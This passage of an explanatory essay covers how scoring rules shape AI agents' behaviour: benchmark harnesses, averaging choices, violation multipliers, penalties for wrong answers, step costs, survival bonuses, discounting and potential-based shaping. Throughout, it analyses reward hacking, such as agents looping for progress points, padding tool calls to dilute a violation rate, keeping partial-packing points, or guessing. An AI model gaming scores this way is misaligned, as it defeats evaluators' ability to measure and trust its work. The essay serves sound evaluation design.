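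Other researchers have built their own harnesses and tested them on the 25 public games. Han and colleagues' harness shows the model images instead of rows of numbers and lets it look again at any earlier frame. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves.

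| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-Private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Official | 40.68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | VISTA | 100.00% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | VISTA | 99.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | Claude Code | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public | Schema | 99.2% |

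The public scores are weaker evidence because the public games are easier and developers can study them while building a harness. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their models came out after the games, so the games may have been in the training data. Self-reported results on these games in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* vary widely. A version of the agent OpenClaw with memory and tools for running code scored 5.2%, while a system of six cooperating agents scored 38.1%.

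Researchers disagree about which harnesses should count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on two settings in its developer interface. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings open to all users but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This seems a reasonable line for a test of how models cope with unfamiliar problems. A company that wants to know what it could achieve with a model would care more about results with the best harness.

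The scoring rule favours some harnesses because it counts only moves in the real game. Agents can think between moves, look through old frames and test plans in a simulation without lowering their scores. The rule therefore encourages them to think for as long as they can before every move. In the VISTA harness, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 30.7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per game. If the aim is to measure how much an agent learns from each observation, it makes sense to leave thinking out of the score, and ARC Prize shows the cost of each run on a separate axis of its leaderboard. The human testers had less freedom to think at length, because the organisers asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game.

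Models may not be told that the number of actions affects their score. At launch, ARC Prize told the model that its goal was to win but did not mention the number of actions. Han and colleagues asked the model to use as few actions as possible, which may explain some of the difference between harnesses.

Scores near 100 also don't show how far an agent outperforms people. In the VISTA harness, Claude Opus 5 finished one game with 80% as many actions as the human baseline and another with 20%, and scored 100 on both. Han and colleagues therefore also report total actions, which were 7,302 for Opus 5 and 17,135 for the human baseline.

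### Choosing an average

ARC-AGI-3 takes the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of its game scores. Alternatives include the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, and the harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of 1/score. Two others are the median, which is the middle score, and the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest.

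Suppose the shop's owner tests two agents for five days, with 20 orders a day. One scores 60 every day. The other scores 90 on four days and 5 on the last.

| Average | Steady agent: 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | Uneven agent: 90, 90, 90, 90, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 73 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 50.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 20.5 |
| Median | 60 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean (without best and worst day) | 60 | 90 |

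If points stand for money, the owner should use the arithmetic mean, because the uneven agent earns more over the week. The median describes a typical day and would stay at 90 however badly the last day went. The geometric and harmonic means give low scores much more influence, and neither works with negative scores. If the uneven agent had scored -20 on the last day, its harmonic mean would be -900, even though its worst score was -20.

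Fleming and Wallace made the classic case for the geometric mean in a 1986 paper on comparing computers. Suppose machine A runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and machine B runs each in 20. If A is the reference, B's times are divided by A's and become 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. If B is the reference, A's times become 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. In general, it ranks machines the same way whichever one is the reference.

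The drawback of this consistency is that the geometric mean gives the two machines equal scores, even though a user who runs each program once waits 50 seconds with A and 40 with B. The argument also applies only to scores calculated by dividing by a reference. Many normalisation methods subtract a low anchor first, and the choice of anchor can then change the ranking even under the geometric mean.

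The arithmetic mean is sensitive to both anchors. Changing them can change which agent has the higher average over several tasks, because stretching one task's scale gives that task more influence on the average. It can't change which agent scores higher on a single task. In the Atari scores, an extreme case, DQN's 2,539% on Video Pinball alone adds about 52 percentage points to its average over 49 games.

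Researchers often reported the median instead, which removes the influence of such games. But a median over 49 games would stay the same if the program's scores on the worst 24 all fell to zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean as a compromise. It pools all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They found that it varies less than the median when there are only a few runs per task. It suits comparisons of learning methods, but it discards the worst quarter of runs, which someone who wants to deploy an agent would check for disasters.

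Evaluators who use a geometric mean have to decide how to handle zeros, because a single zero makes the mean zero. AI GameStore, a set of browser games, sets the median human score at 100 and raises any score below 1 to 1. An agent that matches the median human on nine games and scores 0 on a tenth gets about 63 overall. With a floor of 0.01, it would get about 40.

### An audit of code-optimisation benchmarks

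A floor can matter even more under a harmonic mean. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks in which agents try to make real software run faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, which is an expert's change to the code for the same purpose.

They first tested whether the reference patches still worked on other computers. They ran 740 of them three times on each of four types of cloud machine and applied each benchmark's own standard for a valid speed-up. In the SWE-fficiency benchmark, 411 of 498 patches met the standard every time. In GSO, 39 of 102 did, and in SWE-Perf only 11 of 140 did, mostly because its reference patches hardly changed the running time in the first place. If a reference patch gives no reliable speed-up, an evaluator learns little from comparing agents with it, however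 the scores are then averaged.

Eight systems had public results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency. The two leaderboards ranked nine of the 28 pairs of these systems in opposite order. GPT-5 came seventh on one and second on the other.

GSO and SWE-fficiency differ in their scoring rules as well as their tasks. GSO counts a task as a success only if the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference, so a patch that achieves 94% of the reference speed-up scores zero, the same as one that breaks the program. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference speed-up, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios.

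To separate the effect of the scoring rules from that of the tasks, Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's rule. Disagreements with the GSO leaderboard fell from nine pairs to six. When they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results, disagreements with the SWE-fficiency leaderboard rose to 11. The rules therefore explain part of the mismatch, and the tasks must account for some of the rest.

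The harmonic mean has a sensible origin. A driver who covers the same distance once at 30 km/h and once at 60 km/h averages 40 km/h, the harmonic mean, because the slow trip takes up more of the time. But the mean can give one slow task enormous weight. Suppose that an agent matches the reference on 497 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks and falls to the floor on one. Each matched task adds 1 to the denominator and the failed one adds 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the score is

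498 / (497 + 1,000) ≈ 0.33

instead of 1. The agent can't make up for this elsewhere. Even if its other 497 patches were infinitely fast, the score would stay just below 0.5.

In the real results, the ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each system's score. A single task carried a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score.

The penalty for a failure also depends on how much the expert sped up the program. SWE-fficiency scores a failed or incorrect patch as a speed-up of 1, meaning no change. If the reference patch made the program twice as fast, the ratio is 0.5 and the task adds 2 to the denominator. If the reference made it 1,000 times as fast, the task adds 1,000. The user's program runs no faster in either case, but the second failure adds 500 times as much to the denominator. A developer who wants a better score should therefore concentrate on the few tasks where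 experts found huge speed-ups, and avoid failing any of them.

Chen and colleagues then raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the denominator.

| System | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency, floor 0.001 | Rank on SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 | SWE-fficiency tasks faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
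| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 | 38 |

Six of the eight systems changed rank on SWE-fficiency. The new order disagrees with GSO's on three pairs of systems instead of nine, which suggests that a few failures that counted very heavily caused much of the original mismatch. Eight systems are a small sample, though, and some of the new scores are close. The order of the top two means little, for example, because they scored 0.952 and 0.944.

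A low floor can be right, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the correct one. If one extremely slow function would bring a whole service to a halt, the harmonic mean describes the user's situation better than a count of successes. But evaluators should check that a low ratio means a slow program, because on SWE-fficiency it may only mean that the agent missed an exceptional improvement.

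### Multiplying by a compliance factor

Averages let good results at least partly compensate for bad ones. Sometimes evaluators don't want that, for example when an agent gives a correct answer after reading files it wasn't allowed to open. They can multiply the score by a factor that shrinks with every violation, as the CARLA driving competition does for traffic offences.

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, does this for agents that answer questions from a company's records. One kind of question asks whether a particular employee could have known something on a given date. The agent gets one score for its answer and another for how it searched, and GroundEval combines the two and multiplies the result:

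adjusted score = (answer weight × answer score + search weight × search score) × (1 - v)²

Here v is the violation rate, which covers steps such as opening a record the employee couldn't access or one created after the date in question. A rate of 25% leaves 56% of the score, 50% leaves 25%, and 75% leaves about 6%. Flynt chose the square so that an agent couldn't make up for frequent violations with accurate answers.

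On the questions about what an employee could have known, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a violation rate of 12.4%, which cut its score from 0.468 to 0.359. In one example from Flynt, the agent got the answer wrong, scored 0.384 for its search and committed seven violations. With a search weight of 0.6, its score before any reduction is 0.6 × 0.384 = 0.230, the same as the adjusted score Flynt reports. The factor therefore seems to be missing from this example. This may be because Flynt describes it as acting on aggregate scores, although the formula defines v for a single run.

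The score depends on whether the factor is applied to each question or to the average. Suppose an agent would score 1 on each of two questions before the reduction, with no violations on one and a violation rate of 100% on the other. Applying the factor to each question gives 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. Applying it to the average, with an overall violation rate of 50%, gives 0.25.

The square also penalises the first violations most heavily. Raising the violation rate from 0 to 25% removes 44% of the original score, while raising it from 75% to 100% removes only 6%, so an agent that has already broken many rules has little score left to lose. Because v is a rate over all the agent's tool calls, harmless calls lower it. Seven violations in 14 calls leave a quarter of the score, but seven in 70 leave 81%, so an agent trained on this score could learn to make unnecessary searches. Using a count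 of violations instead would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise agents for working on longer tasks.

A multiplier also needs scores that can't fall below zero. GroundEval's scores run from 0 to 1, but the shop's can be negative. If the owner multiplied raw scores by the same factor, an agent that scored -20 and broke the rules on half its steps would improve to -5.

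## How penalties and step costs change the best policy

The best policy under a scoring function is the one with the highest expected score. Changing the point values can change which policy is best, and in simple tasks a few lines of arithmetic give the value at which the switch happens.

### Multiplying and adding

Suppose the shop's owner triples all her point values, to +15, -30 and 0. Every run's total triples, so every policy's average does too. Multiplying the point values by any positive number k changes each policy's expected score from J(π) to k × J(π), so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists positive scaling among the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies. The multiplier must be the same for every policy, so a factor that shrinks with an agent's violations can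 change the ranking.

Adding a constant is less safe. If the owner adds d points to every step of a run, a run of T steps gains d × T points:

new expected score = old expected score + d × average number of steps

In the shop, every run has 20 orders. Adding 3 points per order, whatever happens to it, changes the values to 8, -7 and 3 and raises every total by 60, so the ranking stays the same. Adding points per step can change the ranking, because some policies take more steps than others. If one policy earns 8 points in 10 steps and another earns 5 points in 30 steps, an extra half point per step raises their totals to 13 and 20. The slower policy ranks first whenever the addition exceeds 3 / 20 = 0.15 points per step.

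*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test tasks for learning algorithms, includes a minimal example of how step rewards change the best policy. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the run. If every step earns +1, the agent should keep going until time runs out. Subtracting 2 from each step's reward, so that every step earns -1, makes it best to end the run immediately.

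Papers often state that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) presents this as a general fact of optimal control, and *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) sketches a proof. The proof uses an equation in which every state leads to another and the run never ends, so every policy collects the constant equally often. In most agent benchmarks, runs end early after a success or a crash, so designers can't rely on this result.

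### The break-even probability

Let a correct order earn b points and a wrong one cost c points, and let p be the agent's chance of getting the order right. On average, an attempt earns

p × b - (1 - p) × c

Skipping earns 0. An attempt is therefore better when p × b > (1 - p) × c. Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p × (b + c) > c, so the break-even probability is

c / (b + c)

With the shop's points, the break-even probability is 10 / (5 + 10) = 2/3, so an agent with a 60% chance of getting each order right does best by skipping them all. If the owner lowers the penalty from 10 to 1, the break-even probability falls to 1/6. Even an agent that is right only 20% of the time then earns an average of 0.2 × 5 - 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points per attempt, so it does best by guessing on every order, even though it gets four out of five wrong.

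| Penalty for a wrong order | Break-even probability | Expected score of the 60% agent if it attempts all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 |
| 1 | 17% | 52 |
| 5 | 50% | 20 |
| 7.5 | 60% | 0 |
| 10 | 67% | -20 |
| 45 | 90% | -300 |

An owner can set the penalty for failure according to how reliable she wants the agent to be. To make attempts worthwhile only when the chance of success is above p, she sets the penalty to b × p / (1 - p), where b is the reward for success. With b = 5, a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 45 points. The penalty rises steeply as p approaches 1, reaching 495 points at 99%.

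The rule applies to each order separately. Suppose the 60% is an average of 90% on easy orders and 30% on hard ones. At a penalty of 10, each easy order then earns 3.5 points on average and each hard one loses 5.5, so an agent that can tell them apart should attempt only the easy ones.

If skipping earns s points instead of 0, the break-even probability becomes (c + s) / (b + c). Giving the agent 1 point for each skipped order would raise it from 67% to 73%, so a small reward for skipping has the same effect as a larger penalty for mistakes.

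### Scoring "I don't know"

Most tests for language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the break-even probability is zero, and a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason why models keep inventing facts. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examines, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than it gives a fair answer with factual errors.

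Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions, with a penalty to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, so the penalty c must satisfy c / (1 + c) = t. Multiplying out gives c = t + t × c, and therefore

c = t / (1 - t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, as in the shop. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Several entrance exams in India do it, and the American SAT used to.

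*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of the proposal, which gives credit for abstaining instead of penalising wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. Subtracting t from all three and dividing by 1 - t gives 1, 0 and -t / (1 - t), the same scores as in the penalty version. The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons between models here because they are all given the same number of questions.

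A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini leads by 4.6 points on accuracy, but it made 56 more mistakes per 100 questions, so any penalty above about 0.08 (4.6 / 56) per mistake puts GPT-5-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

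The same paper tests whether a penalty would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges its answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, the safeguard lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would leave it out. With a penalty of 1, it raised the score whether or not the instructions mentioned the penalty, from 0.18 to 0.30 when they did and from 0.05 to 0.28 when they did not. The paper also reports a gain when the instructions tell the model that mistakes carry no penalty, but that test used a different procedure, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

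Critics can reasonably ask who should choose the threshold, because some mistakes matter more than others. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could injure someone. Kalai and colleagues reply that the choice matters less if the instructions state the threshold, because one model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting to each. If the threshold is unstated, a small penalty favours models that guess and a large one favours models that abstain. But real users rarely state a threshold, as the 2026 paper concedes. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge how much a mistake matters to a user who hasn't stated one. Testing for that would require someone to set an unstated penalty for each question that fits its context.

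The three categories are also crude. A date that is off by a day and one that is off by a century are both wrong, and a biography may contain thirty true statements and one false one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their scheme a "false trichotomy", but they still prefer it to a false choice between right and wrong. That seems fair for short factual questions. For long answers, the scheme gives the same penalty for one false statement as for ten, so once an answer is likely to contain one mistake, the scoring gives no incentive to avoid others.

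OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* argues that better models won't remove the need for penalties, because accuracy will never reach 100% when some questions can't be answered from the available information. A model can still avoid errors on those questions by abstaining, but accuracy alone gives it no credit for that.

Penalties may be hard to introduce in practice. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* points out that companies use benchmarks as a showcase, and new scoring rules would upset their rankings. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench because separate tests for invented facts, which already exist, have little influence if all the prominent leaderboards still reward guessing.

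### Step costs

Designers often subtract points for every step to make an agent finish quickly. Suppose a goal worth +1 is 10 steps away, a pit worth -1 is 2 steps away, and reaching either one ends the run. With a step cost of k, walking to the goal scores 1 - 10k and walking into the pit scores -1 - 2k.

| Step cost | Goal | Pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | -1.02 |
| 0.10 | 0 | -1.20 |
| 0.25 | -1.50 | -1.50 |
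| 0.50 | -4.00 | -2.00 |

If each step loses k points, reaching the goal in ten steps scores 1 - 10k, and reaching the pit in two steps scores -1 - 2k. The goal is therefore better when k < 0.25. Above that, the pit is better because the eight extra steps to the goal lose more than the two points between the exits. In general, the best choice switches when k equals the difference in exit points divided by the difference in steps.

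Standing still doesn't help the agent, since waiting incurs the same step cost as walking. If the agent could decline the run for a score of 0, it would do so at any step cost above 0.1.

The standard example is a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It has four columns and three rows, with one square blocked in the middle row. The exit in the top right corner is worth +1, and the square below it is a pit worth -1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Teaching notes from the Czech Technical University explain that the usual cost of 0.04 per move gives the agent a reason to reach the goal quickly.

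In an exercise from the University of Trieste, students must find every step cost at which the best policy changes. The exercise includes a hint that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the step cost. This is because a policy's expected score equals its average exit points minus the step cost times its average number of moves. Solving the grid without discounting gives three policies to compare for an agent in the square between the blocked square and the pit.

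| Policy | Average exit points | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Push against the blocked square until a slip carries it up or down | 1.000 | 11.342 |
| Go up, towards the +1 exit | 0.753 | 2.329 |
| Step into the pit | -0.818 | 1.376 |

An agent that pushes against the blocked square can only slip up or down, so it never falls into the pit. Going up has a 10% chance of slipping into the pit. Pushing against the square earns 0.247 more exit points than going up but takes 9.013 more moves, so it is best when the step cost is below 0.247 / 9.013 = 0.027. When the step cost is above 1.571 / 0.953 = 1.65, stepping straight into the pit is best. Between these two values, the agent should go up.

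One square further down, the agent can take a short route past the pit or a long one around the blocked square. The long route averages 0.948 exit points in 8.42 moves and the short one 0.756 in 4.13, so the long route scores higher only when the step cost is below 0.045. At the usual step cost of 0.04, the agent takes the long route. Rounding the step cost up to 0.05 would make it take the short route and fall into the pit about 12% of the time instead of 3%.

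The notes from the Czech Technical University also include an example with a step cost of 2, where the agent heads for the nearest exit even if it is the pit, as expected for a cost above the threshold of 1.65. The agent is following the best policy for its points, but an observer might conclude that it can't find the goal.

A designer can keep the step cost without rewarding early failure by also deducting points for the steps that the failure skips. If the run in the first example has a limit of 100 steps, and falling into the pit loses 1 point plus the step cost k for all 100, the fall scores -1 - 100k. This is always worse than the 1 - 10k for reaching the goal. The power-grid competitions penalize blackouts on the same principle.

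### Survival bonuses

Step costs can give an agent a higher score for failing than for going straight to its goal, and so can a bonus for every step. Suppose a goal worth 50 points is 10 steps away, a run lasts at most 100 steps, and the agent gets 1 point for every step. Going straight to the goal earns 60 points, while wandering until time runs out without reaching it earns 100.

With a bonus of m per step, finishing after 10 steps earns 50 + 10m and never finishing earns 100m, so finishing is better only if m < 50 / 90 ≈ 0.56. Even then, a run that finishes at step n earns 50 + n × m, which grows with n, so an agent that can wait safely beside the goal should enter it at the last possible step. In Russell and Norvig's grid, which has no time limit, any positive bonus makes the best policy avoid both exits forever.

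A survival bonus suits tasks in which the agent's goal is to keep the run going. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes these survival tasks, such as keeping a simulated one-legged robot hopping, from tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. In its experiments, agents with positive step rewards tended to stay in the goal-reaching tasks without completing them. A survival bonus is therefore a risky default for a benchmark that mixes both kinds.

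This bias comes from scoring everything after the end of a run as zero, which gives agents a reason to prolong runs when each step earns points and to end them early when each step loses points. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which studies agents that learn rewards from demonstrations, removes the bias by treating the end of a run as a state that continues to earn its own reward. A benchmark designer can do this more simply by giving a successful agent the bonus for all its unused steps. In the example, finishing after 10 steps would then earn 50 + 100 = 150, the same as finishing at the last moment and 50 more than never finishing. An agent that crashes should not receive the bonus for unused steps, because it would then lose no bonus points by crashing.

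### Discounting

Many training methods give later points less weight. They multiply points that arrive after n steps by γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1 called the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, points lose half their weight in about 69 steps, and a penalty 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its size (0.99²⁰⁰).

| Discount factor | Weight after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0000000007 |
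| 0.99 | 0.134 |
| 0.999 | 0.819 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 |

Discounting lowers the break-even probability when mistakes come to light late. Suppose the shop's agent gets 5 points as soon as it sends a correct order, but loses 10 points for a wrong order only when the customer complains 200 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the agent treats the penalty as 1.34 points, and its break-even probability falls from 67% to 1.34 / 6.34 = 21%. An agent trained this way that is right 60% of the time should attempt every order. If the evaluators add up points without discounting, it averages -20 and scores below an idle agent. Its developer may blame the training method, even though the method correctly maximized the discounted score.

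Discounting also gives an agent a reason to delay penalties and collect rewards early. An agent that is certain to crash and lose 10 points can halve its discounted loss in training by putting off the crash for 69 steps. For an agent beside a goal worth 50 points, waiting one more step reduces the goal's discounted value by 1%, or half a point, so a survival bonus below 0.5 per step gives it no reason to wait. So a bonus that is harmless in discounted training can distort an undiscounted score.

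Adding a constant d to the score at every step doesn't change the best policy in a discounted run that never ends, because every policy gains the same total. That total is d / (1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 100d at γ = 0.99. If some policies can end the run earlier than others, the totals differ and the best policy can change.

### Agents that fall short of the theory

These thresholds apply to the best policy, which a real agent may not find. Staying below them removes a reason for bad behaviour but does not guarantee good behaviour. In the example with the goal and the pit, an agent that starts by moving at random will probably reach the pit long before the goal. It may learn that ending the run early saves steps and never discover the goal, even at a step cost well below 0.25.

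The break-even rule also assumes that the agent estimates its own chances accurately, and changing the penalty can't correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the shop's agent is right 60% of the time but estimates 80%. It follows the rule exactly, attempts every order and averages -20 points. If the agent is instead right 80% of the time but estimates 60%, it skips every order and gives up an expected 40 points on each.

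Language models seem to use some internal estimate of their confidence when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model, and then let it abstain without giving it a threshold. The model tended to answer unless its confidence was below 38.6%. That cut-off would be right if a wrong answer lost 0.63 times as many points as a correct one gained. It is too high for plain accuracy and too low when the penalty is at least as large as the reward for a correct answer.

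A model that knows its chance of being correct must still compare that chance with the threshold. Moon gave small open models a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be correct, stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. A model that shifts smoothly around the right threshold can score as little as 0.22, but 0.037 is still very low. These models failed at the comparison itself, so a better estimate of their own accuracy wouldn't have been enough.

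A developer can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, correct that estimate against known results, and have code outside the model withhold the answer if the corrected estimate is below a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer questions get answered, but the correction may not carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, this method scored worse than simply telling the models that they could reply "I abstain".

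The other obvious remedy is to train on many thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method and says that it teaches models to adapt their decisions directly, where an earlier method had failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds. Moon had less success with simpler training. One model trained on two thresholds did not follow others consistently. A version trained on four answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions on individual questions often disagreed with the rule it had been trained on.

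## Points for progress: loops, a proof and case reports

When success is too rare for an agent to learn from, as with Ascension in NetHack, designers often add a shaping reward, which gives points for intermediate progress such as getting closer to the goal. But an agent can often undo its progress and make it again, and if it loses no points for moving back, it can earn more by repeating the same stretch than by reaching the goal. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets points for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

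### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the program gained points for driving towards the goal and lost none for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

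Suppose each metre closer to the goal earns 1 point (the real values were different). A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres gets 40 metres closer to the goal on one half and 40 metres further away on the other.

| Points lost per metre away from the goal | Gain from one loop, radius 20 m | Gain from one loop, radius 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

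If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight to it earns 1,000 points for progress, and 25 of the smaller loops earn the same. Circling earns points about a third as fast per metre ridden, but the program can keep circling after the direct ride would have ended. A penalty for moving away removes the gain from circling only if it is at least as large as the reward for moving closer.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a line of positions with a goal worth 100 points at one end. Each ordinary move loses 1 point. With a 3-point bonus for each move towards the goal, a step forward is worth +2 and a step back is worth -1, so each step forward and back gains 1 point. If a step back also loses 3 points, it is worth -4, and the pair loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

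### Why differences in potential are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair works. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s, which is a situation the agent can be in. A move from state s to state s' then earns the extra reward

F = γ × Φ(s') - Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the rise in potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal.

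To see why this is safe, take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Let G be its discounted total without the extra reward. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) - Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes -γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. Every other potential between the first and the last state cancels in the same way, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The result, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also derives, is

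new total = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) - Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy can't affect Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state before the agent acts. If Φ(sₙ) is 0 in every final state, the extra reward changes every policy's expected total by the same constant. The same holds in a run that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) then shrinks towards zero. The ranking of policies, including which are best, therefore stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

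*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people overstate this result when they say "a loop earns no shaping reward". Suppose an agent is 10 squares from its goal, the potential is minus the distance, and γ is 0.99. Standing still earns 0.99 × (-10) + 10 = 0.1 points per step. Over an endless wait, the discounted sum of these points is 0.1 / (1 - 0.99) = 10. Walking to the goal also earns 10 extra points, so the shaping reward doesn't favour idling.

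The two are equal only if the total uses the same discount factor as the bonus. If evaluators add up these points without discounting, an agent that waits for 1,000 steps collects 100 points. A developer who copies a shaping reward from discounted training into an undiscounted benchmark score can therefore create a survival bonus by accident.

### The potential of the last state

When runs can end in different states, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) may differ between policies and change which one is best. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this observation to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

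The shop's owner could easily run into this problem. Suppose each order has four items, and she gives the agent 1 point for each correct item it packs and takes away 1 point for each correct item it removes. The agent always gets three items right and has a 60% chance of getting the fourth right. It can also skip an order after it has started packing.

| What the agent does with each order | Original points | With packing points, kept at the end | With packing points, potential 0 at the end |
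|---|---|---|---|
| Skips it at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packs three items, then skips it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Packs four items and sends it | -1 | 2.6 | -1 |

The last row gives averages. If the agent keeps its packing points, its best policy is to pack three items of every order and send nothing, which earns 60 points over 20 orders. Taking back the points for whatever is in the box when an order closes restores the original ranking. This means deducting 4 points when the agent sends a perfect order. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the deduction is needed. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

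A time limit needs the same treatment, because otherwise an agent that runs out of time close to its goal keeps the points for being close. An owner who values half-packed boxes can let the agent keep those points, but doing so changes what the score measures.

### What the theorem leaves open

Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. For example, an undiscounted bonus for a checkpoint is harmless if every possible route passes the checkpoint exactly once, because it adds the same amount to every run. But the designer has to know this about the task, while the potential form works without such knowledge.

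Many useful bonuses don't fit the potential-based form because they depend on more than the current state and the next one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an attempt to solve this problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting other bonuses into that form, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change which policy is best. They proposed reducing the bonus to zero by the end of training.

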